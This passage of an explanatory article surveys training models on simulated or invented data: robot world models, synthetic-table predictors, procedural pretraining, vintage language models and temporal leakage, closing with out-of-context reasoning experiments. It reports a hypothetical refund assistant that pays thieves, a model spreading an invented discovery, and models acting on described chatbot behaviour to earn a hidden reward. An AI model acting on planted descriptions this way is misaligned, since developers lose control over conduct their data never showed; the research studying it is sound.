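The SimDist method trains a world model in simulation. An encoder compresses the sensor readings, a dynamics model predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions, and two further networks score the predicted outcomes. The training data include mistakes and recoveries as well as expert performance. On the real robot, a planner compares hundreds of possible action sequences and picks actions whose predicted outcomes score highly. SimDist then retrains the dynamics model on the differences between its predictions and what happened, while keeping the encoder and scoring networks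 frozen.

The scoring networks can stay frozen because they only need to rank situations correctly. A peg close to its hole is better placed than one on the floor, both in simulation and in reality, but the effect of a given push is much more likely to differ.

The team tested a four-legged robot on a Teflon-covered slope, with slippery plastic around its feet. The simulator had varied friction between 0.2 and 1.2, and the slope's friction was probably below that range. Before any real practice, the robot crossed in none of 15 trials, and its dynamics model predicted a firm foothold where the foot slipped. After 35.7 minutes of real data, it crossed in 14 of 15. On memory foam, which the simulator didn't model, its successes rose from 5 of 15 to 15 of 15 after 32.1 minutes of real data. With two competing methods that retrained the policy directly, the robot never crossed the slope. On foam,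 one of them succeeded in 6 of 15 trials and the other destabilized the robot.

SimDist also scored about twice as high as competing methods on two assembly tasks with a robot arm. When the researchers let the encoder change during real practice, performance collapsed because the scoring networks no longer received the kind of input they were trained on. But freezing also limits improvement, since the robot can't get better once the frozen scores stop distinguishing good outcomes from better ones. The researchers adapted the robot to each surface separately, so the results don't show how well a robot adapted to Teflon would walk on carpet.

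### Robots with no real practice

Some recent robots do well in the real world without having practiced there. *MolmoB0T* (2026) compares two policies with identical architectures, one trained on simulated demonstrations and the other on real ones. Over 120 real pick-and-place trials per policy, the one trained on simulated data did significantly better. Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, found that a wheeled robot's success rate was 31 percentage points higher when they trained its policy in simulation than on real data. They say this is partly because a policy in a simulator can practice in the situations its own actions lead to, whereas a fixed set of recordings contains only the situations that someone else got into.

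Other results are more modest. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% on a real arm after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), all five policies scored higher in simulation than in reality on the same 45 layouts. But the policies ranked in the same order in both, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. A simulator can therefore help researchers choose between policies even when its scores are too high.

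The phrase "trained only in simulation" also needs qualification. The humanoid in *FetchMan* (2026) walked to objects and grasped them in 73.3% of real trials without training on any real data from the robot. But its vision came from DINOv3, a network already trained on a huge number of real photographs. With a different pretrained vision network, SigLIP, the success rate on the full task fell to zero. Like the language models that read about Elena Marconi, many of these robots learned about an artificial world after learning a great deal about the real one.

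### How much of this applies to language models

A roboticist can list a simulator's settings and give each one a range. The refund assistant's developer could vary how often customers lie, but only after noticing that the invented customers never lie. A society without lying would also differ from ours in its contracts, passwords, courtship and jokes, and nobody can list every difference or say what range each should have.

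Roboticists partly compensate for effects they can't list by pushing the simulated robot at random. This works fairly well because many missing mechanical effects, whatever their cause, act on the robot as unexpected forces. Differences between societies have no such common form. Even robot simulators model human behavior poorly. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, they usually give simulated people fixed patterns of movement and simple reactions. A policy can learn to exploit those simplifications, and this problem could matter more for a language model because it deals with people almost all the time.

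Failure is also easy to see in robots, because the block falls or the robot doesn't reach the end of the slope. When the refund assistant pays a thief, the transaction looks just like a good one, and the shop may never find out. Language models get a clear signal on some tasks, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and the comparison with robots is closer for those tasks. For honesty or good judgment, developers mostly depend on someone's rating of the answer, which can be wrong in the same way as the simulator that counts a loose part as inserted.

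SimDist suggests one way around the missing signal, since its real-world training uses only prediction errors and doesn't require anyone to label success. Developers could also correct a language model by training it further on real text, which is far cheaper than robot practice. But SimDist used separate networks for the robot's predictions and its scores, so Levy and colleagues could update the predictions without changing the scores. An ordinary language model uses the same weights for its factual claims and its judgments about what to do, so training that corrects the facts of an invented world could also change the values its developers wanted to keep.

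## Can a model trained only on invented tables or texts handle real ones?

Networks that make predictions from tables mostly avoid the problem of correcting facts without disturbing values, because they store almost no facts in their weights. For example, a hospital might have a spreadsheet with one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure and whether the patient survived the year, and want to predict the last column for current patients. For about twenty years the best tool for this was usually *gradient-boosted trees*, a method that combines many small decision trees fitted to that one spreadsheet. Neural networks trained only on invented tables now usually do better on small and medium-sized tables.

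The best known of these networks is TabPFN, short for Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN takes in a whole real table, including the rows with blanks, and fills in the blanks in a single pass. Its weights stay frozen, so its only information about the hospital's patients comes from that table.

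### A hundred million invented tables

To invent a table, a program first picks its size and difficulty at random. It then draws a random *causal graph*, a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The program assigns random numbers to the points that have no causes and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow transforms the numbers, for example with a small random neural network or a decision tree, and adds a little noise. The program chooses some points as columns and another as the column to predict, then records their values as one row. It repeats the process with new random numbers for each additional row. Finally, it distorts and rounds some values and deletes others to imitate the messiness of real tables.

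The columns don't stand for anything. One of them might happen to behave like blood pressure, but no patient or illness lies behind it.

Hollmann and colleagues generated around 100 million of these tables. In each one, they hid the answers in some rows and trained the network to predict them from the rest of the table. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

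A Bayesian forecaster starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. The forecaster updates those probabilities on the data, then averages the predictions of all the possible worlds, giving more weight to the more probable ones. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which extends the method to sorting rows into clusters, writes this as:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Here D is the table so far, x is a new row, y is its missing answer, and π is one possible world. The integral is usually too hard to compute, so TabPFN's developers train a network to output the result directly.

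A small example shows why the training works. Suppose the program invents only two kinds of world, equally often. Bright-capped mushrooms are poisonous 90% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B. In one table, the first two bright-capped mushrooms are poisonous and the third is edible. Out of 1,000 tables from each world, about 81 from A (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081) and about 9 from B start this way. A fourth bright-capped mushroom is poisonous in about 73 of the 81 and 1 of the 9, which is 74 out of 90, or 82%.

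Bayes' rule also gives 82%, though the network never applies it. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so 82% is the best answer over many tables that start this way.

The same example shows what happens when the prior doesn't include the real world. Suppose half of real bright-capped mushrooms are poisonous, and a real table lists ten of them, six poisonous and four edible. A perfect forecaster with this two-world prior would give an 89% chance that the next one is poisonous. More rows wouldn't fix this, because they would mostly push the answer toward 90% or 10%. TabPFN's developers therefore make its prior very broad, for much the same reason that roboticists use domain randomization.

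### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets, scoring each method from 0 for the worst on a dataset to 1 for the best. On the 29 datasets where the task was to sort rows into classes, TabPFN averaged 0.939 without tuning and took 2.8 seconds per dataset. CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, averaged 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. This scoring exaggerates small differences when the methods perform about equally well, but TabPFN also needed just half the training rows to match CatBoost's accuracy with default settings.

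In a more surprising test, the team gave TabPFN the positions of 1,000 photons that had passed through two slits. It predicted the bands of light and dark on the screen behind them much better than a tuned CatBoost did. The random causal graphs used to train TabPFN contain no optics, but it had learned how to fit unfamiliar patterns and could infer this one from the photon positions.

Memorization of real tables also can't explain these results, because the networks never saw any in training. When a language model trained on most of the web does well on a test, it is hard to rule out that the answers were in its training data.

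Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, extended the method to much larger tables, with up to a million rows, still using only synthetic data in pretraining. In September, Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released the successor described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). It was still the newest version in November, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026). Members of the TabPFN-3.5 family rank first on all seven benchmarks in the company's report, including one for tables with text and images. But for images, the model relies on DINOv3, the network trained on real photographs that the FetchMan robot also uses for vision.

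The approach has worked with more than one company's invented tables. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes a Google model that learned entirely from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets and outperforms heavily tuned conventional methods. Kong and Das used invented tables because most large industrial ones are confidential.

TabPFN seems to pick up something about what causes what in a new table, even though it was trained only to fill in blanks. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the causal graph behind a table from TabPFN's internal activity, and the decoder outperformed several traditional algorithms designed for that task.

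### Where the invented tables fall short

Most benchmarks split a table at random into rows with answers and rows without, so both come from the same pool. Real users often need something harder, such as a prediction for a hospital that contributed no data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 real datasets that include many such cases. Networks like TabPFN clearly won on half of the datasets, tied with the best conventional method on another fifth, and clearly lost on 42. A statistical analysis linked their weakness to only two properties of a dataset. One was having more than 100,000 training rows, and the other was *grouped* data, where the rows to predict come from a hospital, country or customer absent from the rows with answers.

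Table size is probably a less interesting problem than grouped data. With enough real rows, a conventional model can learn almost everything from the data, so a good prior helps less. The problem with grouped data seems to come from a false assumption. A network trained mostly on tables where the known and unknown rows come from the same source will tend to treat rows from a new hospital as if they came from the hospitals in the known rows.

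For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the program so that it invented more realistic grouped tables, with the hidden rows drawn from a different group. The new model matched the best conventional methods on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows, though tuned conventional networks still led when larger datasets were included. It is hard to tell how much the new tables helped, because the company also roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and changed how the network reads each cell. On some grouped datasets, it also gave the network each row's group, which the benchmark's standard procedure hides. *Beyond IID* had already found that an earlier TabPFN did substantially better without that procedure.

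Developers have tried the same remedy for change over time. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a 2024 variant trained on invented worlds whose causal rules shift over time. In both cases the developers had to know what kind of difference to expect, as roboticists do when choosing which simulator settings to vary.

Results on medical data are less favorable than those on the general benchmarks. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, tested TabPFN-2.5 on 12 tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive five years. It did better than the best conventional model on 2 tasks and worse on 10. Most of the differences were within 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison favored the conventional models, because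 TabPFN was measured against whichever of the twelve had done best on each task. Some of the datasets also exceeded the 50,000 rows that Prior Labs recommends as the maximum for that version, and the largest had 139,528 patients. Shaktah and colleagues suggest that invented tables may not capture the noise and variety of clinical records, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Brackets before English

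Tables are well suited to invented training data. Hollmann and colleagues point out that a word means much the same thing from one document to the next, while the same value can mean completely different things in two tables. A 7 might be a dose in one and a shoe size in another, so a table network loses little by starting without facts. A language model, however, needs to know what words mean and a great deal about the things they refer to.

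Invented data can still help a language model learn from real data afterwards. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models first on *procedural data*, the output of simple programs, and then on ordinary text or code. One program produced correctly nested brackets, like ([]){}. Others sorted a random sequence, removed its duplicates, or tracked a stack as items were added and removed. Another ran a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes step by step under a fixed rule.

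The team began with tiny two-layer networks and tests of single skills. In a recall test, the network was given 30 labels, each paired with a value, and had to produce the value for one of them. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. This makes sense, because closing a bracket correctly requires finding the one that opened it, perhaps many tokens earlier. For the best procedures, the researchers also trained networks on the same tokens in shuffled order, and the benefit disappeared. The networks had therefore learned the skill from the order of the tokens, not from getting used to the symbols.

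They then tested English web text. After a warm-up of 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed only 55% as much English to predict text as well as a model without the warm-up. The full English corpus had 655 million tokens, so each procedural token replaced about 140 English ones. The savings were smaller for code, where the model needed 67% of the original data, and for mathematics problems, where it needed 86%. Hu and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that training first on formal languages helped more per token than training on natural language.

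Before training the model on English, Jiang and colleagues replaced its *token embeddings*, the numbers that represent each vocabulary item, with random values. The model had to learn every word from nothing but still learned faster, so the advantage could not have come from what it knew about particular symbols.

But procedural training can also do harm. Training a tiny network to remove duplicates lowered its accuracy on one kind of addition from 76% to 45%. On the recall test, the same training raised accuracy only from 11% to 19% when the researchers kept the whole pretrained network. When they kept just the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and reset the rest, accuracy reached 89%. Some of what the network had learned from the invented data evidently interfered with recall.

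It is also unclear whether the savings would hold for a large model. The study's biggest models had 1.3 billion parameters and its longest runs used about 10 billion tokens, while Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion. A model trained on that much text may learn the same skills from the text itself.

### Structure without facts

A model can learn to copy, track a changing state and apply one rule inside another from meaningless data, because these skills work the same way whatever the symbols mean. It can't learn facts this way because they could have been otherwise. No arrangement of brackets implies that Paris is the capital of France. The reduction in the English data needed is consistent with this. A model that can already look back through a text can use more of its training to learn what the text is about, but it still needs text that contains the facts.

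For English, most of the benefit of training on procedural data came through the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Many researchers think these layers store a language model's facts, but procedural data has no facts to store, and Jiang and colleagues don't have an explanation for the result.

The line between structure and fact is also less sharp than it looks, because assumptions about the structure of data can be false. For example, a model may assume that a new hospital resembles the old ones, and sometimes it doesn't. TabPFN's prior consists of many such assumptions, including how complex causal relationships tend to be and how much noise there is. A model trained only on invented data can therefore be wrong about what kinds of patterns the world contains, even though it has learned no facts about particular places such as Paris.

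### Models raised on generated stories

Generated stories contain both structure and content. The best-known collection is TinyStories (Eldan and Li, 2023), millions of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that most 3- to 4-year-olds would understand. According to *TF1-EN-3M* (2025), these stories proved suitable for training models with fewer than 10 million parameters. *TF1-EN-3M* itself adds three million moral fables.

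Newer collections extend the idea to other languages. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) covers Hindi, Marathi and Bengali. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 languages, including Gujarati, Tamil and Sanskrit, and reports that, in preliminary experiments, models trained on synthetic stories were better at completing sentences, continuing stories and keeping characters consistent than models trained only on mixed web text.

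Stories teach all of those things, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model would handle ordinary text. A model raised on TinyStories could probably follow a story in which a boy breaks a kettle and blames his sister. It wouldn't understand a customer asking for a refund on the same kettle, because its stories use only words that small children know. They leave out most of the vocabulary of adult life, such as "invoice", and a model can't learn to use a word it never sees. Researchers mostly value these models for their small size, which makes it easier to study how a language model works inside.

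Broader synthetic corpora avoid this limitation by covering more subjects. *TF1-EN-3M* cites work on machine-written textbooks, which found that carefully chosen synthetic text can be at least as useful as a larger amount of web text. But textbooks are supposed to describe the real world, so this finding doesn't show whether a model can learn from text about an invented world.

### Is a generated story really from another world?

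One could object that GPT-4 learned to write from real text, so a model trained on its stories learns about reality secondhand. The strength of this objection depends on how much information about reality GPT-4 can pass on through those stories.

Procedural data contains very little information about reality. Jiang and colleagues note that a few lines of code can summarize it, so even a billion tokens of sorted numbers contain no more information than those lines and some random noise. The researchers' choices add some information about reality, because they tested ten procedures on real text and code and picked three for their larger experiments. But a choice of three out of ten carries only about 7 bits, less than a single typed character, and their choices of sequence length and training time would add only a little more. TabPFN's program is longer, and its developers revise it after seeing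 how the model does on real benchmarks, so it contains more information about reality. But it is still a program for generating numbers, and it is too small to hold an encyclopedia's worth of facts.

The objection is mostly right about stories. In *Regional Tiny Stories*, GPT-4 drew up the word lists, GPT-4o-mini wrote the new stories, and GPT-4 graded their quality. A small model that learns to write good sentences from such a corpus has learned from human writers through the GPT models. Its success isn't evidence that a model could learn a language from a world with no connection to ours.

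Generators also introduce unintended errors. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "Once upon a time". A model trained on them learns a version of English in which most texts are fairy tales. Books from before a chosen date have their own biases, but their authors can't have learned anything from later writing.

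## What does a language model from the past do with the present?

A vintage language model learns almost entirely from text by people who knew nothing of the present. Researchers can also train a modern model to act as if it lived in the 19th century, a target behavior in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), but that model has still learned from text about later times. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably keep later facts out of its answers.

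### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained their vintage model, talkie, on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used only texts published by the end of 1930 because those are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation, so the two differ mainly in their training data.

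The twin did better on standard tests, partly because the tests include questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models scored about the same on core language understanding and numeracy, and the twin's advantage was clearest on tests of knowledge.

The team also tested the models on programming in Python, which no author in the corpus could have described. They put a few example programs in the prompt, set a new problem, and counted it as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. Vintage models improved slowly with size but did far worse than modern models, whose training data includes code. Every correct answer from the vintage models was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the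 decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that made small random edits to the examples would also succeed occasionally in 100 attempts. The steady improvement with size is better evidence that something carried over. What carried over may be a general skill at copying and adjusting patterns, which requires no knowledge of computers and which other models learn from nested brackets.

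A larger model would show whether the improvement continues. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

### Measuring surprise

TypewriterLM, the model described in *A Language Model from 1913*, is smaller than talkie and has an earlier cutoff. It has 7.24 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, going through the corpus about two and a half times.

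To check whether a model like this lacks later knowledge, researchers measure how well it predicts descriptions of historical events. A language model gives a probability to each token, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole description. *Bits per byte* turns that number into an average level of surprise:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

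A byte is roughly one English letter. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the description scores 1.2 bits per byte. A more predictable description would score lower. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets us fairly compare models that split words into tokens differently.

The TypewriterLM team tested models on descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Their base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the later description more than 100 billion times less probable. Talkie's average rose from 1.138 to 1.605 at its own cutoff. The average for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly level across the decades, so the later descriptions are not harder to predict in general.

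These scores reflect the wording of the descriptions as well as the events. Each description included the year, and many later ones presumably contain names and words that didn't exist in 1913. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise on a different set of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

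### Modern tests in old prose

The TypewriterLM team also gave several models three multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 25%. Two cover school science, and in the third, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy science | Hard science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
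| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scored three points above guessing on the hard science questions. The researchers take this as a sign of real reasoning ability, which seems generous. The model's score on everyday scenes is more interesting, because they traced part of its weakness there to the prose.

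They first removed HellaSwag questions with modern subjects, which left TypewriterLM's score almost unchanged at 36.2%. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0%. Qwen3-4B, a recent Chinese model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. Talkie's score barely changed. The rewriting may have made some questions harder, but that wouldn't explain why TypewriterLM improved.

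TypewriterLM is better at predicting what happens next in a kitchen than its score on the modern test suggests, and the gap looks like covariate shift. A modern model has the same problem on a test from the past.

### Garbled scans

Some of the gap between talkie and its twin probably comes from errors in talkie's training text rather than the age of the ideas. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of that text came from paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4".

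Levine and colleagues trained models on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts and on human transcriptions of the same texts. With equal computation, the models trained on machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer transcription programs built on AI models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of a vintage model.

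The twin learned from web pages, which don't have transcription errors, so comparing it with talkie can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from old subject matter and how much from bad transcription. A second twin, trained on web pages with similar errors added, would help separate the two.

### Facts from after the cutoff

*Temporal leakage* happens when information from after the chosen date gets into the training data. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and a modern document may carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch anachronisms, but it missed some. When they asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

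The TypewriterLM team traced two leaks of information from after their model's training cutoff to library records. The catalog can date a long-running series by its first volume, so volumes published long after the cutoff passed the date filter. The model knew that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

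To estimate how common leaks are, the team asked the chat versions of these models about 1,744 events and had a Gemini model grade the answers. The more lenient of two grading standards required some correct detail that wasn't in the question, and talkie met it for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. The figures for TypewriterLM's best-performing version under the strict standard were 20.3% and 0.6%.

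The low rates for later events are only weak evidence that little leaked, because a model with a poor memory would also fail to report most of what had leaked. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as older ones, about 3% of the later events would have leaked, five times the measured rate of 0.6%. This estimate is very rough, since the measured rate represents only about seven answers, and a few of them could be lucky guesses. A larger model would probably report more of the leaked events because it would remember more.

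Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", which is too strong, since information about Roosevelt leaked into talkie's training data. Leakage is unlikely to explain talkie's Python programs, which stay very close to the examples in the prompt. It would be a much more serious problem for a claim that a vintage model had predicted a war or reinvented a theory, because a single later volume in the training data could contain the answer.

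### Speaking for the period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vintage model represents its own period better than a modern model does, using 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the model has to answer as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have done in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, before Macaulay's memorandum. An 1882 report by the colonial government gave Macaulay the credit, so its account counts as a wrong answer here even though it comes from the same hundred-year period.

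The researchers scored models in two ways, with very different results. With open models, they could compare the probability of the authentic answer with the probabilities of several false ones. The talkie base model gave the authentic answer the highest probability in 39.5% of fill-in questions and 24.9% of questions that called for a passage in a particular voice, compared with 18.2% and 13.6% for its modern twin. Some of this advantage comes from style, since a model trained on the web assigns old prose a low probability whatever its content.

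Talkie did badly when the models had to write their own answers. Its chat version scored 6.3 out of 100 on the fill-in questions and 32.9 on writing in a given voice, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 and 71.4. Authentic passages average about 90 on the writing tasks that used partial credit. Talkie is much smaller than the leading commercial models and follows complicated instructions poorly, so it may have learned more about the period than its answers show.

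Talkie also had trouble sounding like a particular decade. Its chat version's answers read as if written about 13 years after the date in the question, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) notes that talkie's corpus ends in 1930 but also covers many earlier years. TypewriterLM mixes periods in a similar way. When asked to define words, it described a wheel as a disk turned by a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses.

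Modern models tend to exaggerate the past. Underwood and colleagues found that the models' dialogue had too many *thees* and *thous*, and that the women they portrayed were too pious. But strong reasoning models could often spot these faults in their own answers. The researchers suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from better self-criticism rather than from keeping models ignorant of the present, so a model raised in a world is not necessarily the best at describing it.

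### Manners and morals

Evidence on what else carries over is mostly anecdotal. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) includes advice from talkie that a gentleman calling on a lady should send up his card and visit no more than once a fortnight in winter. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* likens the model to an educated gentleman of the imperial era, very well read but "full of bad ideas".

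Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals in post-training, so the advice about visiting cards doesn't show that manners carried over from pretraining. They turned these manuals and other reference works, including cookbooks and letter-writing guides, into example questions and answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's replies and trained talkie to produce replies that scored well, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

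A polite answer from talkie could therefore reflect the manners of 1859, when one of the manuals appeared, or Claude's idea of a good reply. The modern influence was obvious in a smaller version, which answered in listicles after this training. After post-training, talkie ranked the authentic answer first on 25.1% of Chronologic's knowledge and inference questions, down from 44.0%. But it became far better at recalling historical events when asked directly, probably because the base model had never learned to answer questions.

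TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, accepting an answer for post-training only if all its words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This restriction seems to have done little harm. In head-to-head comparisons, their two chat models won 46.5% and 42.0% of the time against GPT-1900, a vintage model tuned on answers that a modern model wrote freely. But Claude wrote the first thousand instructions, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep, so modern taste could still have had some effect.

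The closest experiment on moral outlook is by Yakura and colleagues, though they measured how a model's outlook affects people. They had 240 participants talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict whether the model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. People commonly believe that past societies were more moral than today's, and those who talked to talkie moved further away from this belief. Talkie's verdicts may have seemed worse to them than they expected. But participants were told which kind of model they would be talking to, so their existing ideas about 1930 could also have contributed.

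In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, the historian Breen turned single neurons in talkie up or down and asked it who it was. The replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser and a water-hen. The project is exploratory, and an AI model picked many of its highlights for being surprising, so they don't show what talkie is usually like.

No published study seems to have measured a vintage model's moral values directly. One could compare the probabilities that the base versions of talkie and its twin assign to the same moral statements, which would avoid Claude's influence. Underwood and colleagues suggest a similar test for manners, which would measure how the probability of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date and country in the prompt. They don't think any current model is accurate enough for this. Even an accurate model would mostly reflect people who got into print, who were richer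 and better educated than their contemporaries.

### The past was a real place

Vintage models may also make moving between worlds look easier than it is, because the past shares our physics and psychology. In 1913, objects fell at the same rate as they do now, and people felt jealousy, hunger and love for their children. An invented world could differ in any of these respects, so talkie's success with language and numbers is weak evidence of how well a model trained on such a world would handle the real one.

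Old text also leaves out much more about the present than it gets wrong. The right answer to "Who is the president?" has changed since 1930, which is concept shift, but adding a date to the question removes the conflict. The books in talkie's corpus name no president for 2026. Adding a date can't reconcile the documents about Elena Marconi with reality, because they give a date for a discovery that never happened.

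No archive could reproduce the world in which the imaginary refund assistant learned its job either, because strangers in that world never lie. The old newspapers and court records used to train a model would describe many swindlers.

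## How does text read in training become behaviour, and when is it reversed?

A corpus can teach a habit by showing it repeatedly, as the refund assistant's corpus does with honest strangers, or by describing it. For example, a language model might read that a certain chatbot always answers in German, without seeing any of its answers, and later have to respond as that chatbot. If the model then answers in German, it is using *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing on information from training that the prompt doesn't supply to reach a conclusion or act. The model that cited Elena Marconi in its curriculum advice did the same. This ability lets an invented world affect a model's conduct in situations its documents never mention, sometimes in ways that no reader of those documents would have predicted.

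### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's telephone code, and Albatross gets every answer wrong. The researchers trained language models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of these tasks. They then gave a model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

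At first this failed. After training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored at most 6%. The untrained model scored 2%, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots at work raised it further, but only when combined with the paraphrases.

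It isn't clear why paraphrases matter so much, though the team noticed one likely reason. A model that reads "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to name Smith when asked who the mayor was, because it has learned the fact in only one direction. Paraphrases present the same fact in several orders, so one of them is more likely to match the order used in the test.

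Larger models did better in both families tested. Even the smallest models could recite the descriptions after enough training, so their main difficulty was acting on them.

Combining two facts was harder still. Some documents stated that an invented company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but no document mentioned both Latent and German. When the prompt identified the assistant only as Latent's, the best model averaged 9% across the seven tasks. With one version of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which they could hardly have done without connecting the two facts.

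Small models still have difficulty combining newly learned facts. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes models that were taught single facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested on combining pairs of them. Van der Wal and colleagues had found that copies of models from the same family were highly consistent in ordinary behavior. On this test, however, copies that differed only in their pretraining seed scored between 21% and 32% at 160 million parameters, and between 30% and 54% at 410 million. Training the weakest small copy to imitate a stronger one's internal activity raised its score from 22% to 40%. A model's ability to use new facts therefore seems to depend partly on how it happened to organize what it learned in pretraining.

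A model that reads about an invented world usually also reads text that contradicts it, so it matters which text the model relies on. Berglund and colleagues had two invented news outlets describe the same chatbots differently, and added documents that confirmed which outlet was right about some of the chatbots. When TechNews was right in 75% of the confirmed cases, GPT-3 gave TechNews's description of the other chatbots 92% of the time. When both outlets were right equally often, it did so 60% of the time. This experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

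In their last experiment, rewards turned a behaviour that models had picked up from a description into a habit that no longer depended on it. The team used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for being in German, which the English prompt didn't mention. After 500 training steps, models that had read about Pangolin used German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2 points. Models that hadn't read about it never earned the bonus and stayed at about 0.95. Afterwards, the German-writing models tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

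### Inferring what no document states

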